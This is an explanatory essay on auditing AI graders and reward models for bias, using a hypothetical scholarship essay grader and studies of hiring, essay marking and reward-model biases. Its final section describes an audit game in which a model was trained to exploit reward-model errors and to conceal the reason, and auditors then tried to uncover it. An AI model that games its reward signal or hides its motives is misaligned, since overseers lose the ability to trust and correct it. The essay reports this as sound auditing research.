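Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale of the University of Zurich had four models write short texts on 24 controversial topics. The same models then rated how much they agreed with each text, sometimes with no source given and sometimes with a false one. This produced 192,000 assessments. UZH News' *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* reports that the models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time when they saw no source. When the label named a person from China as the author, agreement with the texts dropped sharply in all four models, including the Chinese model DeepSeek. On geopolitical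 topics such as Taiwan's sovereignty, DeepSeek's agreement fell by up to 75%. Most models also agreed slightly less with a text when the label named another AI as the author.

Graders that agree closely on unlabelled texts may therefore still disagree once a name or nationality appears. But agreeing with a text is different from grading it. A reader can reasonably consider who wrote a text when interpreting it, but the writer's nationality is irrelevant to a grade based on argument and clarity.

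Credentials are a more realistic case, since a grader may receive an applicant's whole file. In *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) had four models score summaries of scientific papers from 1 to 5 on ten criteria. The models scored 500 summaries with only the first author's name, then with an invented CV that was either impressive or unimpressive. Another 1,000 summaries carried the names of famous researchers. An unimpressive CV lowered scores more consistently than an impressive CV or a famous name raised them. Llama3-8B, the smallest model, was the least affected overall.

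Some effects were hard to see because many summaries already had the top score of 5 on several criteria, which an impressive CV could not raise. For their detailed analysis, Sajeva and Merialdo therefore looked for increases among the lowest-scoring tenth of summaries and decreases among the highest-scoring tenth.

This choice creates its own bias, called regression to the mean. Very low marks partly reflect weak essays and partly bad luck, so these essays will on average score higher when regraded. If the scholarship foundation regraded the bottom tenth of its essays without changing a word, their average mark would rise by about 2.3 points, while the average for the top tenth would fall by the same amount. An auditor who had added impressive CVs to the first group and unimpressive ones to the second might wrongly attribute these changes to the CVs. The four models in the experiment gave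 identical scores when the researchers ran it twice, so regrading alone would have changed nothing. But adding any text to a prompt can shift a score up or down, which can produce the same bias.

Sajeva and Merialdo also report averages for all the summaries, which avoid this problem. A placebo, such as a CV with only neutral facts, would have solved it in the selected groups too. The auditor could also subtract the score with the unimpressive CV from the score with the impressive one, which would cancel out any effect of simply adding a CV.

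### Names and other proxies

Most tests for racial or gender bias in hiring change the applicant's name, which works only if the model infers the intended race or gender from it. Without checking this, an auditor cannot tell a fair grader from one that did not make the inference. Gaebler and colleagues checked by asking each model for the applicant's race and gender. In most cases, the answers matched what was intended more than 90% of the time, and the exceptions were mainly weaker models that gave no usable answer. They also removed details that might contradict the new name, such as a mention of a husband or wife.

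A distinctively Black or White name may also suggest a social class or a generation, so a difference in grades between the two groups of names does not show which association caused it. Using many names for each group reduces the influence of any single name, and Gaebler and colleagues used 20. But if most of the names in one group suggest the same social class, adding more like them will not separate the effect of race from that of class.

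Gao and colleagues ran the largest of these hiring tests. They gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real American jobs. The candidates in each pair differed only in name, and the model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether each should get an interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after a correction for testing 14 models.

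Gaebler and colleagues had found that a slightly later version of GPT-3.5 rated Black applicants above White ones, the opposite of what Gao and colleagues found in the earlier version. The two tests used different versions of the model, different jobs and different instructions, so each result could be correct for its own setting. We couldn't safely use either one to predict how GPT-3.5 would treat scholarship essays.

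The average gap also understates how often a name made a difference. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. Most of these differences cancelled out in the average, because the model favored the candidate with the White name in about 1,460 pairs and the one with the Black name in about 2,180. The models always picked their most likely answer, so random sampling does not explain the differences. Swapping one White name for another might have changed just as many decisions, and testing this would have shown how much of the 15% was related to race.

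If names affect a grader, deleting them often fails to solve the problem because of proxies, which are permitted features that carry information about forbidden ones. For example, a postcode may indicate ethnicity. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs from the applications, the differences in outcomes between groups of real applicants changed little. A simple statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from what remained, which might include a job done mostly by women or a dialect spoken mostly by one ethnic group.

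A grader that never sees names would pass a name test even if it were biased, so the auditor also has to test each proxy with its own pairs. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this by adding membership of a university alumni network to anonymous CVs. The university was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly White (Georgetown or Emory). The models they tested favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse.

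A university also signals prestige, region and academic strengths, so the pairs alone could not show that the models were reacting to race. The researchers' best evidence was that altering the models' internal representation of race reduced the gap. An auditor with only black-box access would have to rely on more pairs, perhaps using several universities of each kind and including pairs whose universities differ in prestige but not in the racial makeup of their students.

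### Prompts that hide a bias

The text around an essay or CV can matter as much as the feature under test. Karvonen and Marks began with short, artificial prompts like those in earlier studies. They swapped the names on real CVs and used four different wordings to tell the models not to discriminate. With these prompts, the average racial gap was close to zero.

The researchers then kept the instructions not to discriminate in the prompt and added details an employer might plausibly include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With details about Meta, the gap in interview rates for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

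The effect was hard to predict. The racial gap under the Meta prompt disappeared when the three commercial models had to write out their reasoning before deciding. It came back when the researchers also told the models to accept only candidates in the top 10%, though the reasoning never mentioned race. Auditors who hadn't tested the 10% limit would have reported that asking for reasons solves the problem.

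Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity had caused the gap. They removed those statements and kept the rest of the company description, but the gap stayed about the same. Changing one feature at a time can rule out an explanation for a bias as well as reveal the bias, although the actual cause here remained unknown.

Realism can also make a gap harder to measure. When told to accept only the top 10%, Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone, which left little room for acceptance rates to differ between groups, so the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that test instead. Their prompts were still simpler than real ones because the prompts usually had no detailed job description.

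Context does not always change the result. Gaebler and colleagues reworded their instructions, left out the interviews, and replaced a diverse Texas school district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. GPT-3.5 showed roughly the same differences each time. Nobody can tell in advance which details will matter, so the auditor should test the scholarship grader with the foundation's own instructions, rubric and scale, preferably through the same software that grades the applicants. If the foundation changes the instructions, it should repeat the test.

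This also limits what we can conclude from the most reassuring results in the hiring test by Gao and colleagues. GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap by race or gender over tens of thousands of pairs. But every pair used the same short instruction and a candidate profile in computer-readable form, which is closer to the artificial prompts where a gap went undetected than to the realistic ones where it appeared.

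### When a test finds nothing

Suppose the auditor tests 71 pairs and finds that the dialect versions score 0.3 points lower on average, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.1. The result is not significant, but it is useful because the interval excludes a 2-point deduction. It does not exclude a 1-point deduction, which would still fail some applicants near the pass mark. If the auditor had tested only 20 pairs and found the same average, the interval would have run from −3.1 to +2.5, and the grader could easily have been deducting the full 2 points. A test with 20 pairs has only about a 30% chance of detecting a deduction of that size. Reporting "no significant bias" in both cases would hide this difference, so the auditor should always give the interval.

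An average near zero can also hide effects that cancel out. A grader might take 4 points off dialect essays about science and add 4 to dialect essays about family life. To check for this, the auditor can also compare each placebo version with its original. Those score differences should have a standard deviation of about 5.7 points from random error alone. In this example, the differences between the dialect and placebo versions would have a standard deviation of about 6.9. If the dialect differences clearly vary more than the placebo differences, that is a reason to sort the essays by subject and test each group on new pairs.

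Even a precise null result shows only that the test found no detectable effect of one feature, in the form tested, on the inputs tested. For the scholarship grader, that might mean the dialect as one team of translators wrote it, in essays like the ones in the test, graded under the instructions the foundation used at the time. The result does not cover another dialect, a postcode that points to the same community, or a bonus that the auditor never thought to test. Nor does it carry over to a new model. The racial gap that Gao and colleagues measured changed direction between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, so a foundation that upgrades its grader needs a new test even if nothing else has changed.

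## Comparing grades with human marks and later results

To test a grader with counterfactual pairs, an auditor has to guess which feature matters and submit new essays. An organisation that has already graded thousands of applicants can also check whether those grades agree with human marks, whether equally able groups get equal grades, and whether high scorers do better later.

### How agreement can hide a bias

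Developers and schools usually defend a grader by showing that it agrees with people. Suppose the scholarship grader is perfect except for the dialect deduction, and that people who write in the dialect are as good, on average, as everyone else. If 10% of the essays are in the dialect and each loses 2 points, the overall average falls by only 0.2 points. The correlation between grade and merit, which would be 1 for a perfect grader, is still 0.999.

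The effect on applicants who write in the dialect is much larger. If scores follow a normal curve, their pass rate falls from 50% to about 43%. About 66 of these 1,000 applicants fail when they should have passed, yet the grader still makes the right decision for 99.3% of all applicants.

Correlation also misses a general tendency to mark too high or too low. In the August 2026 audit of 12 models, Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses before collecting data, then had the models mark 2,377 essays from public collections in Portuguese and English. The Portuguese essays were practice for a Brazilian exam marked out of 1,000, and on these every model's marks correlated with the human marks at between 0.47 and 0.56. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had similar correlations, 0.50 and 0.53, but Llama's marks averaged 30 points above the human average and Claude's averaged 189 points below it.

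### Severity and halo

Severity is a grader's tendency to mark everyone low or high. Trained people also vary in severity, but much less than the models do. Two people had marked each of the English essays, and their average marks differed by at most 1% of the score range. The gap between the harshest and most lenient models was 15% to 33% of the range. Comparing the extremes of 11 models with a single pair of people exaggerates the contrast, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people's.

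Severity matters most when there is a fixed pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of the Brazilian essays passed when marked by people but failed when marked by Amazon's Nova Lite. Sunkavalli then measured the model's average gap from the human marks on 100 essays and corrected for it. This reduced the wrongly failed essays to 10% of the total, but another 16% now passed wrongly. The correction removes the average gap but not the disagreements about individual essays.

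The comparison also has to be repeated when the model changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the same essays 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would look like a sudden decline in pupils' writing. Regrading a fixed set of just 20 essays had at least an 86% chance of detecting four of the five version changes in the audit.

Sunkavalli also measured halo, the spillover of one impression into the marks for every criterion. The audit removed the variation in marks explained by essay quality, criterion difficulty and grader severity, then checked whether what remained still rose and fell together across criteria. The planned comparison suggested more halo in the models than in trained people, but it compared Brazilian essays with English ones. When the models and the people marked the same English essays, no model showed more halo than the worse of the two human markers, and Sunkavalli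 considers the question open.

A halo effect could spread the scholarship grader's 2-point deduction evenly over five criteria. An auditor who checked only the language mark would then find only 0.4 points of it.

### Separating the grader, the essay and the group

A regression can estimate several of these effects at once. Suppose people and the AI grader have marked the same scholarship essays. A simple model of the marks is

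mark = overall level + essay + grader + (grader × dialect) + random error

The essay term covers whatever both graders see in an essay, and the grader term is severity, or how harshly each grader marks. The last systematic term is the extra amount the AI adds to or takes off essays in the dialect, compared with people. Suppose the AI is also generally 3 points harsher than people, and the average marks are as follows.

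| Essays | Human mark | AI mark | AI minus human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 60 | 57 | −3 |
| Dialect | 60 | 55 | −5 |

The AI's severity is −3, and its extra deduction for dialect is −5 − (−3) = −2 points. If the difference between the two marks for each essay has a standard deviation of 10 points, the auditor needs about 2,200 essays, 220 of them in the dialect, for an 80% chance of detecting that deduction. This is far more than the 71 counterfactual pairs needed for the same chance, but the marks may already exist.

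*Skewed Score*, by Dubois and colleagues, extends this idea. Its framework treats a score from 1 to 10 as a coarse reading of a continuous judgement and estimates where each score begins and ends, since the step from 5 to 6 may be larger than the step from 8 to 9. An auditor can add a term for the answer's length to test for length bias, or one for the combination of grader and author to test for self-preference. Another term shows whether graders disagree about particular items, which helps to distinguish a consistent difference from noise.

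The method gives a range of plausible values for each effect. Dubois and colleagues suggest setting a limit in advance on how large an effect can be before it matters. If the whole range falls within that limit, the auditor can treat the two graders as equivalent. Their worked examples use simulated marks, so they show how to do the analysis but aren't evidence about real graders.

Sunkavalli used a related method to divide up the variation in the models' marks for the Brazilian essays:

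| Source of variation | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same question | 56.7% |
| Severity of the model | 16.7% |
| A model's particular view of an essay | 14.3% |
| Repeated marking by the same model | 7.8% |
| Differences between questions | 3.5% |
| A model's particular view of a question | 1.0% |

A deduction for dialect could appear in more than one row. If only one model made it, the analysis would mostly count it as that model's particular view of certain essays. If all 12 models made it, the analysis would count it as a real difference between essays.

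### Whether AI marks higher than people

In August 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) reported the opposite pattern to Sunkavalli's. In the experiment, published as *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 first-year bioscience essays in four ways, for example with and without sample human marks. The human average was 66.1. Six of the eight combinations of version and method gave significantly higher averages, by up to 7.3 points. One was 3.6 points lower and one showed no clear difference. The averages were highest when ChatGPT had only the rubric and marked the essays one after another in the same conversation.

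Eleven of the 12 models in Sunkavalli's study marked the Brazilian essays more harshly than people did, and all 11 models that marked the English essays were also harsher than people. AI graders are therefore not consistently generous or consistently harsh.

The averages also hid large differences on individual essays, where Kay and colleagues found gaps between the AI and human marks ranging from −24 to +21 points. On average, the AI would give about 66 to an essay that a person had marked 50, and about 67 to one marked 80. Some of this narrowing is regression to the mean, because each essay had only one human mark and the researchers used that mark to choose the essays.

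Sunkavalli avoided this problem by sorting the English essays by one person's marks and comparing the AI's marks with a second person's. The compression was still clear in two of the four sets of essays, but it disappeared in one and reversed in the other. So the compression is real for some tasks, but one experiment with single human marks probably overstates it.

A project led by the University of Cambridge (2026) tested newer models on more than 750 psychology essays. Its report, OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, found that the models' combined mark fell in the same degree class as the human mark for 63% of essays at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan, so a good result at one university is weak evidence of a good result at another.

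The three models agreed with one another much more than with human markers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between any two models was above 0.74, while agreement between their combined mark and the human marks ranged from 0.33 to 0.61. The AI marks also rose slightly with an essay's length, sentence complexity and range of vocabulary, which had almost no relationship with the human marks. The models' agreement with one another is weak evidence of accuracy because it may partly reflect a shared tendency to reward these features.

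### Comparing groups of equal ability

A lower average for one group does not establish bias, since the groups may differ in merit. The regression handles this by comparing two marks for the same essay, but it assumes that the AI spreads its marks as widely as people do. Suppose the AI pulls every mark halfway towards 60, and essays in the dialect have an average merit of 56. The pull raises their average to 58, and the 2-point deduction brings it back to 56. The AI and human averages then match in both groups, so the regression does not detect the deduction.

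The obvious alternative is to compare only essays with the same human mark, but that can make a fair grader look biased. Suppose that 60% of the variation in human marks within each group reflects merit and the rest is random error. Among essays that a person gave 60, those in standard English have an average merit of 60. Those in the dialect were more often lucky, and their average merit is

56 + 0.6 × (60 − 56) = 58.4

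A fair grader would mark the dialect essays 1.6 points lower, and the auditor might mistake this for a penalty for dialect. The auditor can avoid this error by matching the essays on one human mark and comparing the AI's marks with a second. The second human marker will also average 58.4 for the dialect essays, so the false gap disappears.

Johnson and Zhang, whose work is cited by Tes, compared racial and ethnic groups and found that a scoring algorithm seemed to treat them differently.

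### Estimating a group gap with fewer queries

If the organisation has human verdicts but has not yet run the grader on all the essays, it can choose which ones to grade. Hartmann and colleagues developed a method for this in *Audit Me If You Can*, which estimates how much more accurately a grader ranks the members of one group than those of another. For the scholarship, the auditor would calculate, within each group, the chance that a deserving applicant scores above an undeserving one, and subtract one figure from the other.

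The method trains two small language models to imitate the grader, starting with a small balanced sample of graded texts. Both must match the scores seen so far to within a set tolerance, but one makes the gap between the groups as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible. The true gap should lie between the two. The auditor then submits to the grader the texts on which the two models disagree most, because those scores will rule out the most possibilities, and retrains both models. The auditor repeats these steps until the two estimates of the gap are close enough.

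| Task | Permitted error in the gap | Queries, new method | Queries, balanced random sample | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hate speech | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 | 41 times |
| Detecting hate speech | 0.05 | 80 | 452 | 5.7 times |
| Inferring professions | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 | 5 times |
| Inferring professions | 0.05 | 148 | 212 | 1.4 times |

The 41-fold saving came from a classifier in which the researchers had planted a large gap of about 0.14. The professions test used a commercial model, GPT-4.1-mini, whose actual gaps ranged from about 0.02 to 0.045. An auditor who guessed zero in that test would always have been within 0.05 of the actual gap, so the saving at that level of precision has little practical value. The fivefold saving is a better guide to what an outside auditor could expect.

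The savings also exclude the cost of human marking. Each test used about 50,000 texts that already had a correct answer and a known group. Essays rarely have both, and human marking is usually the main expense. The repeated training also takes a lot of computing.

This measure would also miss the dialect deduction. Taking 2 points off every essay in the dialect leaves those essays in the same order, so the grader ranks applicants equally well within each group. Hartmann and colleagues say their approach could work with other measures, such as the gap between the groups in how many deserving people pass. The foundation would need one of those measures.

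### Evidence from schools

Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), in *The black box of AI assessment*, argue for trusting a grader that nobody can fully explain. They help run No More Marking and sell the service they describe, so they have a commercial interest as well as an unusual amount of data. Their AI judges choose the better of two pieces of children's writing and agree with people 82–83% of the time, while two people agree with each other about 85% of the time.

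They also split schools between AI and human judges, and found that pupils' results in one session predicted their results in the next about equally well under both. In Australian schools, the AI's marks rose with age, quickly at first and then more slowly, as earlier research would predict. Christodoulou also reads the cases where the AI and a person disagree most. She reports that in most of them the person pressed the wrong button or was misled by bad handwriting, so some of the disagreement should count in the AI's favour.

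This is good evidence that the AI rewards roughly what teachers reward, but much weaker evidence against a small bias towards one group. If the scholarship grader compared random pairs of essays, 18% of pairs would contain exactly one essay in the dialect, and the 2-point deduction would reverse the right choice in about 4.7% of those. That is less than 1% of all comparisons, small enough to fit easily within the gap between 82–83% and 85%.

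The other results would not reveal a deduction for dialect either. A pupil who writes in a dialect this year will probably do so next year, so repeating the deduction would not make the two years' results less consistent. It would also lower the growth curve for those pupils by the same amount at every age, without changing its shape.

As a further safeguard, Christodoulou and Wheadon have people make 10% of the judgements, and a person sees every piece of writing twice. They expect this to expose serious faults immediately. Those judgements could also reveal a bias against one group, but only if someone sorts them by group. Regulated exams in England will have human marks for comparison for now, since Ofqual's *Principles of AI use in marking* confirms that an AI may not be the only means of deciding a student's mark.

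The two list work they have yet to do, including comparing the AI's results with reading and mathematics tests, handling unusual answers and checking whether AI marking changes what teachers teach.

### Later results

A grade should predict something outside the marking process, such as success at university. Later results can also be used to test for bias. If the grader takes 2 points off essays in the dialect, scholarship winners who write in it will have about 2 more points of merit than other winners with the same grade, so they should do better at university than their grades predict.

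The test needs many students. Suppose each point of merit adds half a point to the final university mark, so the winners who write in the dialect finish about 1 point ahead. If final marks vary with a standard deviation of 10 among students with the same scholarship grade, the foundation needs about 860 of these winners for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It has about 430 a year, so it would have to wait for two years of winners to graduate.

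It would also see results only for the people it chose, and the scholarship money may have helped them. University examiners may also dislike the dialect. If they take 1 point off these students' final marks, the advantage disappears and the scholarship grader looks fair.

### The four-fifths rule and New York's audit law

American employers have long used a simpler check, the four-fifths rule, under which a selection procedure raises concern if one group's pass rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. In the scholarship example the ratio is 43.4% / 50% = 0.87, so the grader passes. The deduction would have to exceed 3 points for the grader to fail.

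The ratio also depends on how competitive the award is. If only the top tenth of standard English writers won a scholarship, the same 2-point deduction would leave 7.4% of dialect writers with one, a ratio of 0.74, and the grader would fail the test with the same bias. The four-fifths rule also doesn't account for sample size. With only 50 applicants who write in the dialect, a fair grader with a 50% pass rate would produce a ratio below four fifths about 6% of the time by chance. With 1,000, a standard significance test would easily detect the fall from 50% to 43%, even though the grader would pass the four-fifths test.

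The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines' approach conflicts with Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. On 8 December the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces that law, voted 2–1 to withdraw its selection standards, including this rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. Employers can still be liable under Title VII for a procedure that disproportionately excludes a group. Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026) reports that the commission also stopped requiring tens of thousands of companies to report demographic data on their workforces,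 a requirement that had stood for 60 years. Outsiders may therefore have less data for comparing groups.

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, and the city has enforced the law since 5 July 2023, as Akin Gump's *Postponement of NYC Law Regulating Use of AI in Employment Decisions* (2023) explains. The audit compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity. For a tool that gives scores, it compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio between the groups' rates, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

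Even a careful audit of this kind could miss a penalty for dialect, because dialect is not one of the law's categories. If a quarter of an ethnic group writes in the dialect and the rest in standard English, the group's pass rate falls only from 50% to 48.4%, a ratio of 0.97.

In December 2025 the State Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one. The city has agreed to most of the recommended changes, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts that the responsible agency will enforce the law more aggressively now that it has more money and staff.

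### When the human marks are biased

All the comparisons with human marks measure the AI's bias relative to people's:

AI's deduction = human deduction + difference between them

If human examiners also take 2 points off essays in the dialect, the difference is zero and the regression shows no bias. The foundation might conclude that the grader is fair, even though it reproduces the examiners' bias. Correcting the AI's marks until each group's average matches the human one would also reproduce that bias.

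Kay and colleagues suggest comparing the AI's grade with a mark that several people have agreed on, but that mark would still reflect any prejudice all the markers share.

The foundation can also test the examiners with counterfactual pairs, giving the two versions of each essay to different examiners. If they give the standard English versions 2 points more, and the AI is no harsher on the dialect than they are, then the AI also deducts about 2 points. Examiners who speak the dialect could be another comparison, though they might be too generous.

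The auditor can still draw a conclusion if the human deduction is uncertain. Suppose the evidence puts it between 0 and 3 points. If the AI is 1 point harsher than people on essays in the dialect, it deducts between 1 and 4 points, so it is biased whatever the exact figure. If it is 1 point more lenient, it could be giving anything from a 1-point bonus to a 2-point deduction. The foundation could then say that the AI treats these applicants better than its examiners did, but not that it treats them fairly.

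## Searching for biases and objectives nobody has named

Counterfactual pairs and regressions can measure a bias only after someone has suspected it. An auditor who has never heard of the company in the scholarship example will not test whether essays that praise it score higher. Finding such a bias means listing many features that might affect the grade, testing them all, and using new essays to recheck those that show an effect. Language models now do much of this work, because they can read thousands of texts, suggest features and write the edited essays for counterfactual pairs.

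### Where suspects come from

An auditor can start with the essays, before seeing any grades. Arcuschin and colleagues found the religious bias in Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions this way. They sorted each set of applications into ten groups by similarity, took three applications from each group and asked a language model which features might affect a decision. For each suggested feature, a model wrote one version of an application that strengthened the feature and one that removed it. A quality check then discarded 42% of the suggestions because the edits also changed something else.

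The search found the gender and race biases that Karvonen and Marks had found by hand in the same CVs, and some that nobody had listed. QwQ-32B offered interviews 4 percentage points more often to candidates with better Spanish, although the job description did not mention languages. Two Gemma 3 models approved loans 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often when the application had a formal tone, a bias similar to the scholarship grader's deduction for dialect. The search is limited to biases that the language model suggests.

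An auditor can also look for features that the highest-scoring essays share. This works well for common features and badly for rare ones. Suppose the auditor reads every scholarship essay that scored above 88, which is about 1% of the total. Among 10,000 essays from the whole country, only about 10 praise the company, and each has less than a 3% chance of scoring that high even with the bonus, so the auditor would probably see none of them. In the company town, where 1 in 5 essays praises the company, about 40% of the essays above 88 would do so, and an attentive reader might notice.

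In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) automated this approach for Skywork-V2-8B, a reward model that outputs only a number. They collected answers to questions on 20 topics and the reward for each answer. A language model looked for features more common in the high-scoring answers, without being told that the aim was to find biases. Other models then added each feature to an answer or removed it, changing as little else as possible. A feature counted as a bias if it raised the average reward but Claude Sonnet 4.5, standing in for human judgement, preferred the version without it. They kept the most promising features, had a language model generate variations on them and repeated the test.

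The variations matter because a wrong guess can lead to a right one. On questions about politics, one of the sampled answers happened to contain a typing error, which started this line of guesses:

| Round | Feature | Average change in reward | How often Claude preferred the version with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
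| 2 | Extra space between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Three spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The reward model gave lower reward to the errors that prompted the search but higher reward to extra spaces, which few people would have thought to test. The search also found that, on questions about made-up events, the model might reward a short, unsourced quotation from a named official. The researchers suspected a broader bias towards invented details and tested for it. Answers with such details earned 2.52 more reward on average than answers without them. A feature that a search finds may therefore be one example of a broader bias.

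The grader's mistakes can also reveal candidate biases. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) starts with pairs of answers, one better than the other, and a list of seven known biases, such as a preference for length. A large "teacher" model rewrites the worse answer in each pair to appeal to one of these biases. The grader then picks an answer and explains its choice. When it picks the worse one, the researchers ask it to explain its faulty reasoning further. The teacher reads the explanations, names biases that could account for the mistakes and merges any that overlap.

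To check a candidate bias, the teacher works it into the wrong answers in JudgeBench, a separate set of 620 pairs with objectively correct answers. If the grader makes more mistakes than on the original pairs, the candidate is added to the list used in the next round. Over at most four rounds, the method accepted between 14 and 48 biases for each of seven small open-weight graders, including preferences for novel information and for answers that match the source text word for word. The biases raised the graders' error rates by an average of 6.9 percentage points. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the method accepted fewer biases for larger graders: 48 for the smallest, 27 for the middle one and 19 for the largest.

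Lai and colleagues then used ten biases from the smallest grader to build a harder test for leading models. GPT-4o chose wrongly in 74.7% of the pairs, and Doubao-Seed-1.6, the most robust of the five models, in 20.4%. The test included only pairs that another model had misjudged twice, so these rates are a poor guide to how often the models err in ordinary use. But they show that searching a small, cheap grader for biases can reveal weaknesses in an expensive one.

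A scholarship foundation has no objectively correct marks to check the AI's marks against, but it could look at the essays where the AI and a human marker differ most, as Christodoulou does for school writing. Like reading the top essays, this works poorly for rare features, because a 5-point bonus is small compared with the usual 10-point spread of differences between the two marks.

### The cost of many guesses

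Suppose a search proposes 200 features, and none of them affects the scholarship grader at all. If the auditor tests each one at the usual 5% level, about 10 will look significant by chance:

200 × 0.05 = 10

The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Each feature must then pass at 5% / 200 = 0.025%, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm in the whole search at or below 5%. At this stricter threshold, the 1.96 in the earlier formula for the number of pairs becomes 3.66, so detecting a 2-point deduction takes about 182 pairs per feature instead of 71.

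The auditor can reduce this work by screening every feature loosely and then retesting those that pass on fresh essays. If one of the 200 features really lowers the grade by 2 points, about 11 features will pass the first round, and only those need the strict test. Each plan in the table has an 80% chance of finding the real deduction.

| Plan | Pairs for each feature | Total pairs | Expected false alarms |
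|---|---|---|---|
| One test at the 5% level | 71 | 14,200 | about 10 |
| One test with the correction | 182 | about 36,400 | 0.05 |
| Screen at 5%, then retest survivors with a correction for 11 tests | 93, then 150 | about 20,250 | 0.05 |

When the grader gives only a yes or no, the auditor counts the pairs in which the feature changed the answer. Suppose it changed 60 answers, 40 in the applicant's favour and 20 against. A split at least that uneven would happen about 1% of the time if the feature had no effect. That would be good evidence if the auditor were testing only one feature, but if 200 features with no effect were tested, about two would produce such a split by chance. To pass a threshold corrected for testing 200 features, the split would have to be at least 45 to 15. Arcuschin and colleagues used this kind of test with the correction. They also stopped testing a feature early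 when the evidence was already clear or was unlikely to become so, which reduced the number of queries by about a third.

Even a careful search can produce candidates that later tests do not confirm. Wang and colleagues applied the correction to held-out data, removed duplicates and features that people would not mind, and ended with 17 candidate biases. On another set of questions, which the search had not used, 10 of the 17 were significant. This final test was stricter, so some of the other seven may be real, but an auditor should not report them as findings.

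BiasScope has no such safeguard. It accepts a candidate if the error rate rises at all, so a harmless edit that reversed a few verdicts at random would pass nearly half the time. Luck alone can't explain the average rise of 6.9 points that Lai and colleagues measured. If harmless edits each changed a fifth of the verdicts at random, those that passed would show an average rise of only about 1.4 points. Many of the biases are therefore probably real, but the published test doesn't show how many of the 48 in the longest list are.

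Length may also explain part of the rise, because the teacher's rewriting tends to make the wrong answers longer. On a different set of pairs, the edits raised one grader's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%. When the researchers cut the edited answers back to about their original length, the error rate fell to 27.9%. They conclude that length is not the main cause, since some effect remained. But most of the rise disappeared, which may be because the answers were shorter or because the cuts removed the material that carried the bias.

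A confirmed list of biases can also guide retraining. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a search that found six suspected biases, including a preference for polished or prestigious language, using just 50 pairs of answers. Retraining three reward models on examples built around such biases made them more resistant to superficial features and left their general accuracy largely intact.

### From separate biases to a common objective

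A list of confirmed biases does not show whether they have a common cause. In 2025, Anthropic built a model whose many odd habits shared a single cause, then challenged other researchers to find it. In exercises like this, called audit games, the organisers plant the behaviour themselves, so they can check the auditors' answers.

The organisers invented 52 errors that reward models might make. One was that reward models give high scores to recipes containing chocolate, even recipes for omelettes. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented all 52 errors as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model learned to exploit these errors and also exploited others it had never been trained to exploit.

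Anthropic took this as evidence of an objective because the habits have nothing else in common. If the model had simply learned 47 separate habits, there would be no reason to expect it to exploit the five errors the organisers had held back. It exploited those too, as would be expected if it was trying to please reward models and used any error it knew about.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, provide some evidence that the documents alone did not teach the model all 52 habits. They repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B and measured the model's behaviour at each stage. After the model had studied the documents, they trained it to prefer answers that exploited some of the errors, and it then exploited the five held-back errors more often too. The documents alone cannot explain that increase. Training the model to imitate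 high-scoring answers did not have the same effect on the held-back errors. Two models can therefore show the same trained habits but differ in whether those habits come from an objective.

The reward may simply have strengthened everything in the documents, without the model having any aim. Both projects therefore also tried errors that the model had not seen before the test. Anthropic concluded that its model had a general tendency to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly.

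The organisers also trained the model not to admit why it behaved as it did. They then gave it to four teams who knew only that something was wrong with it. After an open investigation, each team received one of the 52 habits and had to explain its cause and list the other habits with the same cause. Three teams succeeded. On the fastest team, one researcher found the crucial evidence in 90 minutes.

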